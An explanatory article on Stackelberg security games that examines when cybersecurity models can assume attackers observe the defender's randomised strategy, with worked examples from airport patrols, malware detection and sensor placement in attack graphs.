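# Defender as leader, attacker as follower: when security models can assume that attackers observe defences

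## What does it mean for one side of a security game to move first?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Security researchers use it to work out how a defender should spread limited guards, patrols or sensors against an attacker who looks for gaps. Many of their models are Stackelberg games, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, chooses after observing that commitment. In the textbook case, two firms decide how much to produce, and one fixes its output before the other. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that the defender is often the leader in cybersecurity models, on the assumption that the attacker will observe the defence and react to it.

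The alternative is a simultaneous game, in which neither side observes the other's choice before acting. The choice between the two models matters in practice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) points out that they can recommend different strategies to the same player, and describes two working systems built on the leader-follower model: ARMOR, which plans police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns armed marshals to American commercial flights.

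### Targets, strategies and equilibria

A security game has a defender with limited resources, a set of targets, and an attacker who chooses a target to hit. Suppose a company has two servers, A and B, and one intrusion sensor. A break-in at A, if the sensor is elsewhere, gains the attacker 3 and costs the company 3. A break-in at an unmonitored B gains the attacker 1 and costs the company 1. An attacker who picks the monitored server gets caught and loses 1, while the company loses nothing. (The figures are only for illustration.)

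Write D⁺(t) for the defender's payoff when the attack falls on target t and t is covered, D⁻(t) for the payoff when t is uncovered, and A⁺(t) and A⁻(t) for the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases. The formal definition that Korzhyk and colleagues use has one key condition:

D⁺(t) > D⁻(t) and A⁻(t) > A⁺(t), for every target t.

Covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attacker chooses that target. The definition does not require a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The server example is not zero-sum, because the company gains nothing from the penalty a caught attacker suffers.

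A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as placing the sensor on server B. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the defender draws the actual deployment: the sensor might go on A with probability 2/3 and on B with probability 1/3. Any mixed strategy x gives each target a coverage probability p(t), the chance that the target is defended:

p(t) = the sum of the probabilities x gives to all deployments that cover t.

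With one sensor and two servers this is trivial, but a single deployment can cover several targets. If one patrol route covers targets 1 and 2, another covers 2 and 3, and the defender tosses a fair coin between them, the coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on t, and the attacker's, are then

D(x, t) = p(t)·D⁺(t) + (1 − p(t))·D⁻(t)

A(x, t) = p(t)·A⁺(t) + (1 − p(t))·A⁻(t).

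An attacker can also mix, hitting each target t with probability y(t). D(x, y) and A(x, y) are then the averages of these payoffs, weighted by y(t).

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what that player believes the other is doing. If the company leaves the sensor on A all the time and the attacker knows it, the attacker's best response is B, which pays 1 rather than −1. In symbols, y is a best response to x if

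A(x, y) ≥ A(x, y′) for every alternative y′.

A Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a simultaneous game, is a pair of strategies x\* and y\* that are best responses to each other:

D(x\*, y\*) ≥ D(x′, y\*) for every x′, and A(x\*, y\*) ≥ A(x\*, y′) for every y′.

In the server example, the company monitors A with probability 2/3, and the attacker hits A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Neither side has a reason to change given what the other is doing, because the attacker expects a payoff of 1/3 from either server and the company expects to lose 3/4 wherever it puts the sensor.

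In the Stackelberg version the attacker sees the probabilities before choosing. Let r(x) stand for the attacker's best response to x and, where several responses are equally good for the attacker, for the one the defender likes most. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of this response rule together with the defender's best commitment against it:

choose x to maximise D(x, r(x)).

If the company monitors A with a probability p below 2/3, the attacker chooses A, and the company's expected loss is 3(1 − p), which is more than 1. If p is above 2/3, the attacker chooses B and the expected loss is p. The company therefore wants the smallest p at which the attacker still chooses B, which is 2/3. Its expected loss is then 2/3 rather than 3/4. At exactly 2/3 the attacker is indifferent between the servers, and the definition assumes that the attack falls on B. A company that distrusts this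 assumption can set p at 0.67, so that the attacker strictly prefers B. This raises the expected loss by only about 0.0033 units.

### One game, three payoffs

The company's coverage was the same in both versions of the server game, and only the attacker's reply differed. A leader can gain much more than the company did, and can do so with a strategy that would make no sense in a simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a standard two-by-two game. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

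| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the simultaneous game, the row player gets one unit more from a than from b whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0 against c, and 3 rather than 2 against d), so the row player picks a. The column player can work this out and picks c, which gives the column player 1 against a, while d gives 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore a with c, and the row player gets 1.

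If the row player instead commits publicly to b, the column player no longer has to guess. Against b, c gives the column player 0 and d gives 1, so the column player chooses d and the row player gets 2. Commitment turns b from a bad strategy into a good one. Against d, the row player would still earn more from a than from b, but only b leads the column player to choose d.

Suppose finally that the row player can commit to a mixture, playing b with probability q and a with probability 1 − q, and that the column player sees q. The column player expects 1 − q from c and q from d, and so is willing to choose d as long as q is at least 1/2. When the reply is d, the row player expects

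3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q,

which grows as q shrinks. The row player therefore puts as little weight on b as will still secure d. That means q = 1/2 and a payoff of 2.5. With q any lower, the column player switches to c and the row player gets 1 − q, never more than 1. At exactly one half the column player is indifferent, and the figure of 2.5 relies on the tie going the row player's way. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows how little hangs on this here: a mixture of 0.49 on a and 0.51 on b makes d strictly better for the column player and yields 2.49, and finer adjustments come as close to 2.5 as anyone likes.

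The gain over the simultaneous game, here 1.5, is the row player's first-mover advantage. It depends on the column player seeing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A column player who saw the result would answer a with c and b with d, and the row player's average payoff would be 1.5, less than the 2 from simply committing to b. This example does not settle what real attackers can see of a randomised defence.

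We can draw only limited conclusions about security from this game, because it breaks the condition that coverage helps the defender. If c and d were targets, a would be the deployment that leaves c open, since the column player gets more from attacking c against a than against b. But the row player also gets more from an attack on c when c is open (1) than when it is guarded (0). The example shows that a player can gain a lot by leading in games generally, but not how often this happens in security games.

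### Earlier, bound and observed

In ordinary speech, "moving first" combines three ideas: acting earlier, being bound to the choice, and having the other side see it. The row player's payoffs of 2 and 2.5 depend on the choice being binding and visible. Timing matters only because nobody can observe a choice before it is made.

A Stackelberg leader must be unable to back out of its commitment, and the follower must know what that commitment is. Suppose the row player commits to b on Monday, and the column player chooses on Friday without learning of it. The column player reasons as in the simultaneous game, expects a and plays c, so the row player gets 0, which is worse than making no commitment. It is nearly as damaging if the commitment is not binding. Conitzer observes that a row player who merely announces b would always want to switch to a and gain an extra unit. The column player anticipates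 this, ignores the announcement and plays c.

Game theory treats an earlier move as simultaneous if the other player doesn't know what it was when choosing their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are playing a simultaneous-move game. The same is true of a company that configures its sensors in January and an attacker who arrives in June, if the attacker can find out nothing about the configuration before choosing a target.

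Game theorists express this with a game tree, a diagram in which each branching point is a moment of choice. When a player cannot tell certain branching points apart, those points form an information set, and the player has to make the same choice at all of them. Bošanský and Čermák use information sets to model imperfect observation in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. A tree can show the defender moving first and still describe a simultaneous game if all the attacker's branching points lie in one information set. Pawlick and colleagues call simultaneous games "games of prior commitment" because each player commits before knowing the other's move. Commitment in this sense does not make either player a leader.

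Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) formalise this point in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*. They call two game structures behaviourally equivalent if, apart from labels, the players' plans of action lead to the same end points in both. They prove that this holds exactly when a series of elementary changes of two kinds turns one structure into the other. The first kind swaps the order of moves that the later mover cannot observe, or makes them literally simultaneous. The second merges or splits consecutive decisions by the same player. Swapping two unobserved moves therefore leaves essentially the same game. However, they caution that players may not regard the two orders as equivalent, since only the first mover can fear, or hope, that someone is spying. This matters for security because a configuration set in January can leak before the attacker makes a decision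 in June, while that decision cannot leak before it is made. The two orders are exactly equivalent only when both sides are sure that the first move will not be observed.

People do not follow the principle perfectly either. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, varied the timing of moves that the other players could not observe. Timing alone affected behaviour slightly in both kinds of game. These were laboratory games without attackers, so they give little reason to build a timing effect into a security model.

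### Why a mixed commitment never costs the leader

In any two-player game with finitely many pure strategies, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy is not harmed when the follower observes that strategy. In some games, however, a leader who has to reveal a definite choice does worse as a result.

For any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the simultaneous game, the leader can get at least its equilibrium payoff by committing to x\*. Since y\* is a best response to x\*, so is every pure strategy that y\* uses with positive probability. Under the tie-breaking rule, the follower chooses the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff. That payoff is at least the leader's average over the pure strategies in y\*, which is its Nash payoff. The leader's best commitment therefore also gives it at least the Nash payoff.

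The proof depends on the tie-breaking rule. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives a more general result that also covers games in which ties matter. Without the rule, a leader may face a range of possible equilibrium payoffs instead of a single figure, and the paper shows that this range, taken as a whole, is at least as high as the range of Nash payoffs. The same holds when the comparison is with correlated equilibria, in which the players act on private signals from a common random source. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, which matters for any model with several independent attackers.

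Commitment to a pure strategy carries no such guarantee, because the proof starts with the leader committing to x\*, which a leader confined to pure strategies cannot do if x\* is a mixture. In Conitzer's example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who visibly commits to Rock loses to Paper every time, while one who visibly commits to playing each option with probability 1/3 does as well as in the ordinary game. The company with two servers also does worse with a pure commitment. If it visibly bolts the sensor to A, the attacker takes B and the company loses 1. If it bolts the sensor to B, it loses 3. Both losses are larger than the expected loss of 3/4 in the simultaneous game, while the visible mixture lowers the expected loss to 2/3. A pure commitment helped the row player in the two-by-two game, but the Nash equilibrium there was itself in pure strategies, so the row player could always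 have committed to a and kept the equilibrium payoff of 1.

Ties cause more trouble in practice than the small adjustments above suggest. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) points out that they are common in security games. An efficient defence avoids giving any target more or less coverage than it needs, which tends to leave the attacker indifferent between several targets. The usual solution is for the defender to shift a little coverage so that the attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. This works when the defender can move coverage freely between targets, but it can fail when each resource covers a fixed set of targets, as with an air marshal's round trip or a patrol route.

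Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and a single resource that must follow one of four schedules. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium mixes three of the schedules equally and gives the defender a payoff of −1/3 if the attacker, though indifferent, hits the second target. But every small change to the mixture makes some other target more attractive than the second, and the best payoff the defender can secure near that strategy is −2/3. With a different mixture, half on the first schedule and half on the fourth, the defender can secure about −1/2. A planner who trusted the equilibrium figure would therefore overestimate the value of the defence and choose the wrong strategy. For games with such constraints, they propose ranking strategies by the payoff the defender can secure through small adjustments, however the attacker breaks the remaining ties.

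## Why do cybersecurity models usually let the defender move first?

The practice of making the defender the leader came to cybersecurity from physical security, where ARMOR and IRIS were two of its major applications. Researchers have offered several reasons for it. Some, if true, mean that attackers do observe defences, while others only make this a cautious or convenient assumption.

### From airport checkpoints to computer networks

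The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR to place road checkpoints in August 2007 and to schedule dog patrols that November. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, explain that the police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and that a fixed timetable would let attackers learn where the gaps were. Giving every road the same chance of a checkpoint would also be inadequate, because some attacks would kill people while others would cause only financial losses. In the model, the police choose a combination of roads for the checkpoints. Each of several types of adversary then observes the checkpoint policy and either picks a road to attack or decides not to attack. The police move first because potential attackers can watch the schedules over time before they choose.

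Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009), in *IRIS*, argue similarly for the air marshals that the defender has to protect flights all the time, whereas the attacker can watch and strike when success seems most likely. The argument is weaker here because marshals travel undercover, so a terrorist could take the same flight every week and still not know how often a marshal was aboard. Korzhyk and colleagues mention that when officers are undercover, attackers may act without gathering costly information about security, and a simultaneous game may be the better model.

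Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, proposed applying the techniques of security games to computer systems. MacQueen, Wright and colleagues (2020) later did so in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, which models an organisation that cannot run every malware detector. None of the 86 tools in their data detected more than 84% of the vulnerabilities that the malicious files targeted. In their model, the organisation draws a small set of tools at random, and the attacker, who knows the probabilities, picks a vulnerability to exploit. They justify having the defender move first by saying that an attacker can typically observe the defender's actions over time, as with randomised patrols. However, it is much harder to see which scanners a company ran on an uploaded file than to see a patrol at an airport, and an attacker would probably have to infer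 the scanners from which files got through.

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) describes two more uses in networks. In one, the defender decides where to run intrusion detection systems, and the attacker observes the distribution of placements and plans around it. The other is moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses, so that attackers cannot rely on what they learned earlier. The attacker in these models knows how likely each configuration is, but not which is in place.

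Many cybersecurity models have no leader, but when there is one, the convention is to give that role to the defender. Pawlick and colleagues say only that cybersecurity models often cast the defender as the leader. Collins and colleagues class just five of the 80 technical papers they reviewed as Stackelberg games, and 18 as normal-form games, in which the players move simultaneously. The count of five may slightly understate the use of leader-follower reasoning, since each paper gets one label and at least one game in another class also uses a Stackelberg equilibrium.

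### Defences come first, and attackers look

The simplest reason is that organisations install defences before anyone attacks them. This timing alone does little to justify the convention, because the game is still simultaneous if the attacker cannot observe the defender's move. But early installation gives attackers time to look, and it makes a defence hard to change at short notice, which is part of what commitment requires. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both points, describing defensive strategies as "often observable and persistent, remaining unchanged after deployment".

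Moving target defence is meant to keep changing, but in their model the rule behind the changes stays the same. The defender protects one target per round, and the rule gives each target's probability of being protected, based on what both sides did in the previous round. An attacker who watched for long enough could estimate these probabilities even though the protected target kept changing. How well this argument applies to a real system depends on how often the defender rewrites the rule. An administrator who can replace it in minutes is much less committed to it than an airport that has to retrain its staff.

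Reconnaissance is a better reason, because it explains how the attacker comes to know the defence. In their overview of the airport and air marshal systems in *Security Applications*, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) say that the model reflects how terrorist organisations plan attacks, with extensive surveillance and long planning cycles. Network intruders also scan and probe their targets, though how much they learn about the defences this way is a separate question. If reconnaissance does reveal the defender's strategy, the attacker in fact observes it before choosing an attack, and the leader-follower order follows from that.

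Some recent models assume this from the start. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a paper on sensor placement, considers a setting where "reconnaissance reveals the defender's pure sensing configuration", so the attacker sees the complete configuration before choosing an attack. An observer of ARMOR could learn far less, because even someone who knew the checkpoint probabilities would not know where tomorrow's checkpoints would be.

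In *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025), the defender announces a policy for rotating configurations, such as an algorithm for hopping between network addresses. The adversary observes this policy and then decides how long to spend on reconnaissance to find vulnerabilities. Since the reconnaissance happens after the adversary has learned the policy, the adversary must have learned it some other way, perhaps through a leak or published software. The assumption has a practical benefit. Once the defender has announced a policy, the adversary can treat the defender's behaviour as a known feature of the environment and solve an ordinary optimisation problem.

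### Kerckhoffs's principle

A modeller who doubts that attackers see everything may still want to assume that they do. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Collins and colleagues point out that Stackelberg games follow this principle, because the attacker learns about the defence before deciding how to attack. People who test the safeguards on AI models now also commonly assume an attacker who adapts to the defence.

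In a security game, the mixed strategy is roughly like a cipher, and the result of the random draw is like its key. This comparison helps explain models that combine a visible leader with a secret defence. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator that manages many small energy sources as if they were one plant. The operator makes small, secret changes to the power output of some devices and checks whether the expected traces appear in voltage readings elsewhere. If a trace is missing or distorted, someone may have tampered with the system. The operator is the leader, and the attacker responds to its strategy. This is consistent with keeping the changes secret if the attacker knows how the operator generates them but not the particular sequence.

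Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers. It does not say that the enemy will in fact know the system, so it supports observation only as a cautious assumption. It is also less cautious in a Stackelberg game than in cryptography. If a designer assumes that a cipher is public and the enemy turns out not to know it, the cipher is no weaker. A leader's strategy, however, may work only because the follower sees it. In the two-by-two game above, committing to b gave the row player 2 when the column player saw the commitment and 0 when the column player did not. The principle is a good reason to choose a defence that still works when attackers know it, but it is no reason to choose one that works only when they know it. (For the simplest airport games the two coincide, because the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game.)

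### When the model gives a worst case

Modellers often describe the defender-first order as a worst-case analysis, on the grounds that an attacker who knows the defence must be more dangerous than one who does not. In a zero-sum game the description is exact. The attacker's best response is then, by definition, the attack that hurts the defender most. In the notation used above,

D(x, r(x)) = the minimum of D(x, t) over all targets t,

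so a defender who maximises the left-hand side also maximises the payoff that it can guarantee against every possible attacker. Game theorists call this the maximin strategy.

The two-server example becomes zero-sum if the attacker is no longer penalised for getting caught. If the company monitors A with probability p, it expects to lose 3(1 − p) from an attack on A and p from an attack on B. Setting p = 3/4 minimises the larger of these losses, making both equal to 3/4. The company can openly commit to this mixture, because even an attacker who knows the probabilities cannot raise its expected loss above 3/4.

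With the penalty of 1 restored, the company's best commitment falls to p = 2/3, with an expected loss of 2/3, because an attacker who fears getting caught is easier to steer towards B. But if the attacker chooses A, the company expects to lose 3 × 1/3 = 1. That could happen if the attacker doesn't care about getting caught or hasn't observed the defence. For example, an attacker who guesses that the sensor spends half its time on each server expects 1 from attacking A and 0 from attacking B, and so chooses A. A company that wants a guarantee should still set p at 3/4, which limits its expected loss to 3/4 whatever the attacker knows or wants.

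The Stackelberg model therefore makes an extreme assumption about the attacker's knowledge but not about the attacker's goals. When the game is not zero-sum, even the assumption about knowledge may not be pessimistic. As the proof above shows, the leader does at least as well when the attacker sees its mixed strategy as in any Nash equilibrium. The company expects to lose 2/3 when the attacker observes the probabilities and 3/4 in the simultaneous game, so assuming observation is optimistic here. However, if the attacker sees the sensor's actual position, the company's loss rises to at least 1.

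Korzhyk and colleagues give another example in which these notions of caution lead to different strategies. The defender has one resource and three targets. The targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gains more from catching the attacker at some than at others. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, the defender should cover each target with probability 1/3. To maximise its own worst payoff, it should cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. These two aims are equivalent in a zero-sum game.

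*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an intruder who moves through a network step by step, and the worst-case label fits it. The attacker tries to maximise the probability of success and the defender tries to minimise it, so the solution is the deployment that does best against the most capable attacker. The paper also defends its order of moves as realistic, saying that it "reflects the operational setting in which the defender commits first" and the attacker adapts after observing the deployment. Defenders do often commit first, but the model also requires the attacker to know with certainty which nodes are protected. The worst-case argument justifies that assumption better than the appeal to operational practice does.

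### What each side needs to know

An attacker who observes the defender's strategy can respond without knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas an attacker in a simultaneous game needs those payoffs to predict the strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the assumption that attackers know these payoffs much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be why the deployed systems used the Stackelberg model. An observing attacker who is indifferent between targets would still need to know which one the defender prefers, but the small adjustments described earlier usually remove such ties.

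This is a real advantage, but it doesn't establish whether attackers observe defences. The attacker no longer needs to know what the defender wants, but still has to know what the defender does, which is also a demanding assumption. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) makes both assumptions, since its attacking team sees the defending team's protection strategy before acting and the payoffs are common knowledge.

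The defender gets no such relief. It still has to know the attacker's payoffs to predict the response. If the penalty for getting caught in the server example is c instead of 1, the attacker is indifferent between the servers when

p = (3 + c) / (4 + 2c).

The company's best commitment is p = 3/4 if the penalty c is 0, 2/3 if c is 1 and 5/8 if c is 2. If the company thinks c is 1 when it is really 0, it will set p at 2/3. The attacker then expects to gain 1 from attacking A and 2/3 from attacking B, so it attacks A. The company loses 1 on average, whereas setting p at 3/4 would have limited its average loss to 3/4.

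### Why commitment can be easier to compute

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) that the leader in a two-player game can find its best mixed strategy by solving a set of linear programs. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables, and standard software solves large ones quickly. Let R(i, j) be the leader's payoff and C(i, j) the follower's when the leader plays pure strategy i and the follower plays j. Let x(i) be the probability that the leader plays i. The method has four steps.

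1. Pick one of the follower's pure strategies, j, and suppose that the leader wants the follower to choose it.
2. Find the probabilities that maximise the leader's payoff, Σ x(i)·R(i, j), while making j a best response. This means that Σ x(i)·C(i, j) ≥ Σ x(i)·C(i, k) for every alternative k, where each sum runs over the leader's pure strategies. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.
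3. Repeat this for each of the follower's other pure strategies, ignoring any that no mixture can make a best response.
4. Commit to the mixture that gave the leader the highest payoff.

The leader can ignore mixed responses, since under the tie-breaking rule none of them gives it more than the best pure response does.

The earlier calculation for the two servers used this method with two programs. The lowest expected loss is 1 if the attack falls on A and 2/3 if it falls on B, so the company uses the solution for B.

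There is one program for each of the follower's pure strategies, and the total solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. By contrast, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-complete" in general, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class for which computer scientists know no fast general method. Part of the difficulty is that both players may have to mix strategies, and each player's probabilities must make the other willing to mix.

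This computational advantage is limited. In zero-sum games a linear program also finds a Nash equilibrium, so commitment is no easier to compute in exactly the games where the worst-case argument is strongest. The polynomial method also doesn't cover ARMOR's problem, because the police faced several possible types of adversary. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), who developed ARMOR's algorithm, explain in *Playing Games for Security* that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other hard problems quickly. To apply the four steps directly, the police would need a separate linear program for every combination of responses. With four types of adversary, each choosing among five roads or no attack, that makes 6⁴ = 1,296 programs. ARMOR's algorithm instead uses a single program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. It outperformed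 earlier methods in the researchers' experiments, but such programs can still take very long to solve.

The number of possible deployments can also make these models hard to solve. Tsai and colleagues point out that three guards can cover ten sites in 120 ways, and the air marshals had to consider tens of thousands of flights a day. IRIS became practical because its algorithm works with the coverage of individual targets or schedules instead of listing every full deployment. Computation is also a problem in repeated games. Cheng and colleagues accept the leader-follower model for moving target defence, but find that solving it takes so much computation that they propose a different kind of strategy, which enforces a fixed linear relation between the two sides' long-run payoffs. At its best, this strategy performs as well as the Stackelberg solution.

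Ease of computation is a reason to like a model, but it isn't evidence that the model is true. It is a stronger reason to use the model when the modeller has shown that the defender's strategy would also do well against attackers who don't observe it.

### Criticisms of the models

Collins and colleagues mainly criticise game-theoretic models of cybersecurity for leaving out most of the defender's uncertainty about who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do, not for the order of moves. They link this omission to a change in how researchers use equilibria. In classical game theory, an equilibrium usually predicts where the players' behaviour will settle, and nobody has to calculate it beforehand. In cybersecurity, it is meant as advice to the defender, who has to compute it in advance and then deploy it. This requires a full description of the game, including the attacker's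 options and payoffs.

Defenders rarely know enough to describe the game fully. An organisation may be able to estimate what a breach would cost it, but the attacker's costs and expected gains are much harder to measure. Many models use payoffs without units. In one influential intrusion detection game, a false alarm costs the defender 1 and a missed attack costs 5, and Collins and colleagues see little justification for that ratio in real systems. Most models also assume a single attacker, although a defender under frequent attack may not know whether one group or several are responsible. Collins and colleagues know of no extensive use of game theory in cybersecurity practice, which they attribute to these gaps.

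They judge some Stackelberg models of moving target defence more favourably. These models derive payoffs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which experts rate how severe software flaws are and how easy they are to exploit. If attackers use only publicly disclosed flaws, the defender can also find the attacker's options with a commercial scanner. But the solution is still an incomplete plan, because it specifies what share of the time each configuration should be in use but not how quickly to switch or in what order.

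## What must the attacker observe: the probabilities or the actual set-up?

Suppose a company has two equally valuable servers and one sensor, and an attack succeeds unless it hits the server with the sensor. The company tosses a fair coin to decide which server gets it. An attacker who knows about the coin toss but not its result succeeds half the time, while one who knows where the sensor is can attack the other server and always succeed. With ten equally valuable servers and nine sensors placed at random, an attacker who knows only the probabilities succeeds 10% of the time, and one who knows which server has no sensor still always succeeds.

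In ordinary speech, both attackers have observed the defence. The standard Stackelberg security game models only the one who knows about the coin toss, and who therefore learns the mixed strategy but not the realised deployment, the defence in place after the random draw. Korzhyk and colleagues stress that committing to a distribution over deployments differs from drawing a deployment at random and then committing to it. In the second case, an observing attacker would know the result of the draw.

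Randomising does not help a defender if the attacker sees the actual deployment in time to respond to it. The attacker then chooses the best reply to each deployment, so the defender's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from the deployments in the mixture. An average cannot exceed the largest payoff in it, so the defender would do at least as well by always using its best single deployment. Lin, Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* and conclude that randomising can help only while the attacker cannot see which deployment was drawn.

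### Daily patrols and standing configurations

An attacker can learn the probabilities without learning the draw if the defender draws repeatedly. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the usual story, in which the defender must choose a course of action every day, while the attacker can watch for a long time before acting once. The defender so builds a reputation for a particular mixture. The airport checkpoints fit this story if the police redraw them each morning.

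The assumption that attackers know the probabilities but not the actual set-up often fails for a firewall rule or a patch level that stays the same for months. An attacker who finds an outdated program on a server today will probably find it there tomorrow. Watching for longer would not reveal the probabilities, because the administrator made at most one random draw. The attacker either knows the set-up or has little idea of it. To know only the probabilities, the attacker would need another source, such as a leaked copy of the software that makes the draw.

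A set-up that stays the same for months can still fit the standard model if attackers cannot see it. A sensor that only copies passing traffic may give an attacker nothing to detect, so its position could stay secret for years. The model fails when the attacker can learn the set-up and act on it before the defender changes it.

### One sensor in a six-node network

Willie Kouam and Stefan Rass work through a small network in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. An intruder starts at node A and wants to reach the target T. Two short routes lead there, one through B and one through C, and a longer route goes through D and E. If the route has no sensor, the intruder reaches T in time with probability 0.80 on a short route and 0.35 on the long one. The defender has one sensor, which never misses an intruder, and can put it on B, C, D or E.

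An intruder who sees the sensor on B goes through C, and one who sees it on C goes through B. If the sensor is on D or E, both short routes are open. The intruder succeeds with probability 0.80 in every case, the same as with no sensor.

Now suppose the defender puts the sensor on B or C with probability 1/2 each, publishes these probabilities and keeps the result of the draw secret. The intruder's chance of success is then

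- 1/2 × 0.80 = 0.40 through B,
- 1/2 × 0.80 = 0.40 through C, and
- 0.35 through D and E, where there is never a sensor.

So the intruder's chance of success is at most 0.40, half the figure for a visible sensor. No other mixture is better for the defender, because at least one of the short routes must be free of the sensor at least half the time. If the defender chose among all four nodes with equal probability, the intruder could take a short route and succeed with probability 3/4 × 0.80 = 0.60.

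Kouam and Rass allow the defender only pure strategies. They argue that people who defend company networks need clear decisions and often find randomised responses hard to implement. This concern is reasonable for patching, since nobody would choose at random to leave a server vulnerable. It is less convincing for sensors, because the defender in their model already redeploys at random times, and choosing the nodes at random as well would add little difficulty.

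The restriction also changes the meaning of their main comparison between attackers with full, partial and no information. The fully informed attacker knows the deployment, the partly informed attacker has probabilistic beliefs about it, and the "blind" attacker treats every possible deployment as equally likely. But the defender always chooses one definite deployment, so there are no true probabilities for these beliefs to match. The less informed attackers are in effect guessing about a fixed fact, and the defender can exploit the way they guess.

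In the six-node network, a blind intruder rates B and C equally. If the defender can predict that the intruder will pick B, it puts the sensor there and the intruder always fails. An intruder who anticipated this would pick C, but Kouam and Rass assign the blind attacker uniform beliefs, so their attacker does not reason about the defender. They therefore compare an intruder who sees the sensor, and succeeds with probability 0.80, with one whose guess the defender can predict, and who never succeeds. This comparison leaves out the intruder who knows the correct probabilities but not where the sensor is, and who succeeds with probability 0.40, so it overstates how much a defender can lose when an attacker learns its strategy.

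Their example of partial information tilts the intruder's beliefs slightly so that B seems better protected than C, but then mistakenly sends the intruder through B. With the two labels swapped, the defender similarly knows which way the beliefs lean and puts the sensor on the route the intruder will take. Kouam and Rass prove more generally that a defence designed for a known distribution of attacker beliefs does at least as well, on average over those beliefs, as the Stackelberg value. This is plausible, since an attacker with mistaken beliefs cannot do better than one who knows the deployment. But the defender has to know how the attacker's beliefs are distributed, which may be harder than finding out whether the attacker has seen the sensors.

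### Three larger networks

Kouam and Rass also apply their three information regimes to attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through a system, for two robots and a web application. They assume that the attacker makes two moves and the defender returns once per unit of time, on average.

All three regimes led to the same defence and the same results for the MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods around factories and warehouses. Its attack graph has 16 nodes, 24 links, four entry points and four targets. Many pairs of entry points and targets have only one route between them, and node 15 lies on every route from the first entry point to three of the targets. Knowing that node 15 has a sensor is of little use to an intruder who cannot avoid it. With five protected nodes, the optimal defence reduced the attacker's chance of success to 0.025, compared with 0.167 when the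 defender guarded the shortest routes.

Unguard is a deliberately vulnerable web application that the software company Dynatrace built for testing. Its graph has 33 nodes and 57 links, with four largely separate lines of attack and no single bottleneck. The three regimes gave different defences here because an attacker who learns that one line of attack is blocked can switch to another. Under the optimal defences, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 0.375 with one protected node to 0.09 with five. The most valuable nodes to protect were those on several lines of attack, such as a database that lay on two of them.

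The third system, a modular robot arm called MARA, has a graph of only nine nodes and nine links. The best defences concentrated on the nodes nearest the targets. For both MARA and Unguard, Kouam and Rass found that the deployment designed for a fully informed attacker was not always the best one against attackers with partial beliefs.

These results suggest first checking whether every route passes through a few points that the defender can protect. If so, what attackers can see hardly matters. It does matter in networks with many alternative routes, but the case studies do not measure how much a hidden draw would help. Kouam and Rass test a random defence, which performed poorly, but it places sensors without regard to the attack routes. It resembles the careless mixture over all four nodes in the small network more than the calculated mixture over B and C.

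### Planning a route against a hidden draw

Lin and colleagues study one game under three assumptions: neither side observes the other, the attacker sees the exact sensor configuration, or the attacker sees the probability of each configuration but not the one actually drawn. The defender decides where to put sensors, which types to use and where to process their data, within limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms. The attacker picks routes through the network and may attack several targets at once.

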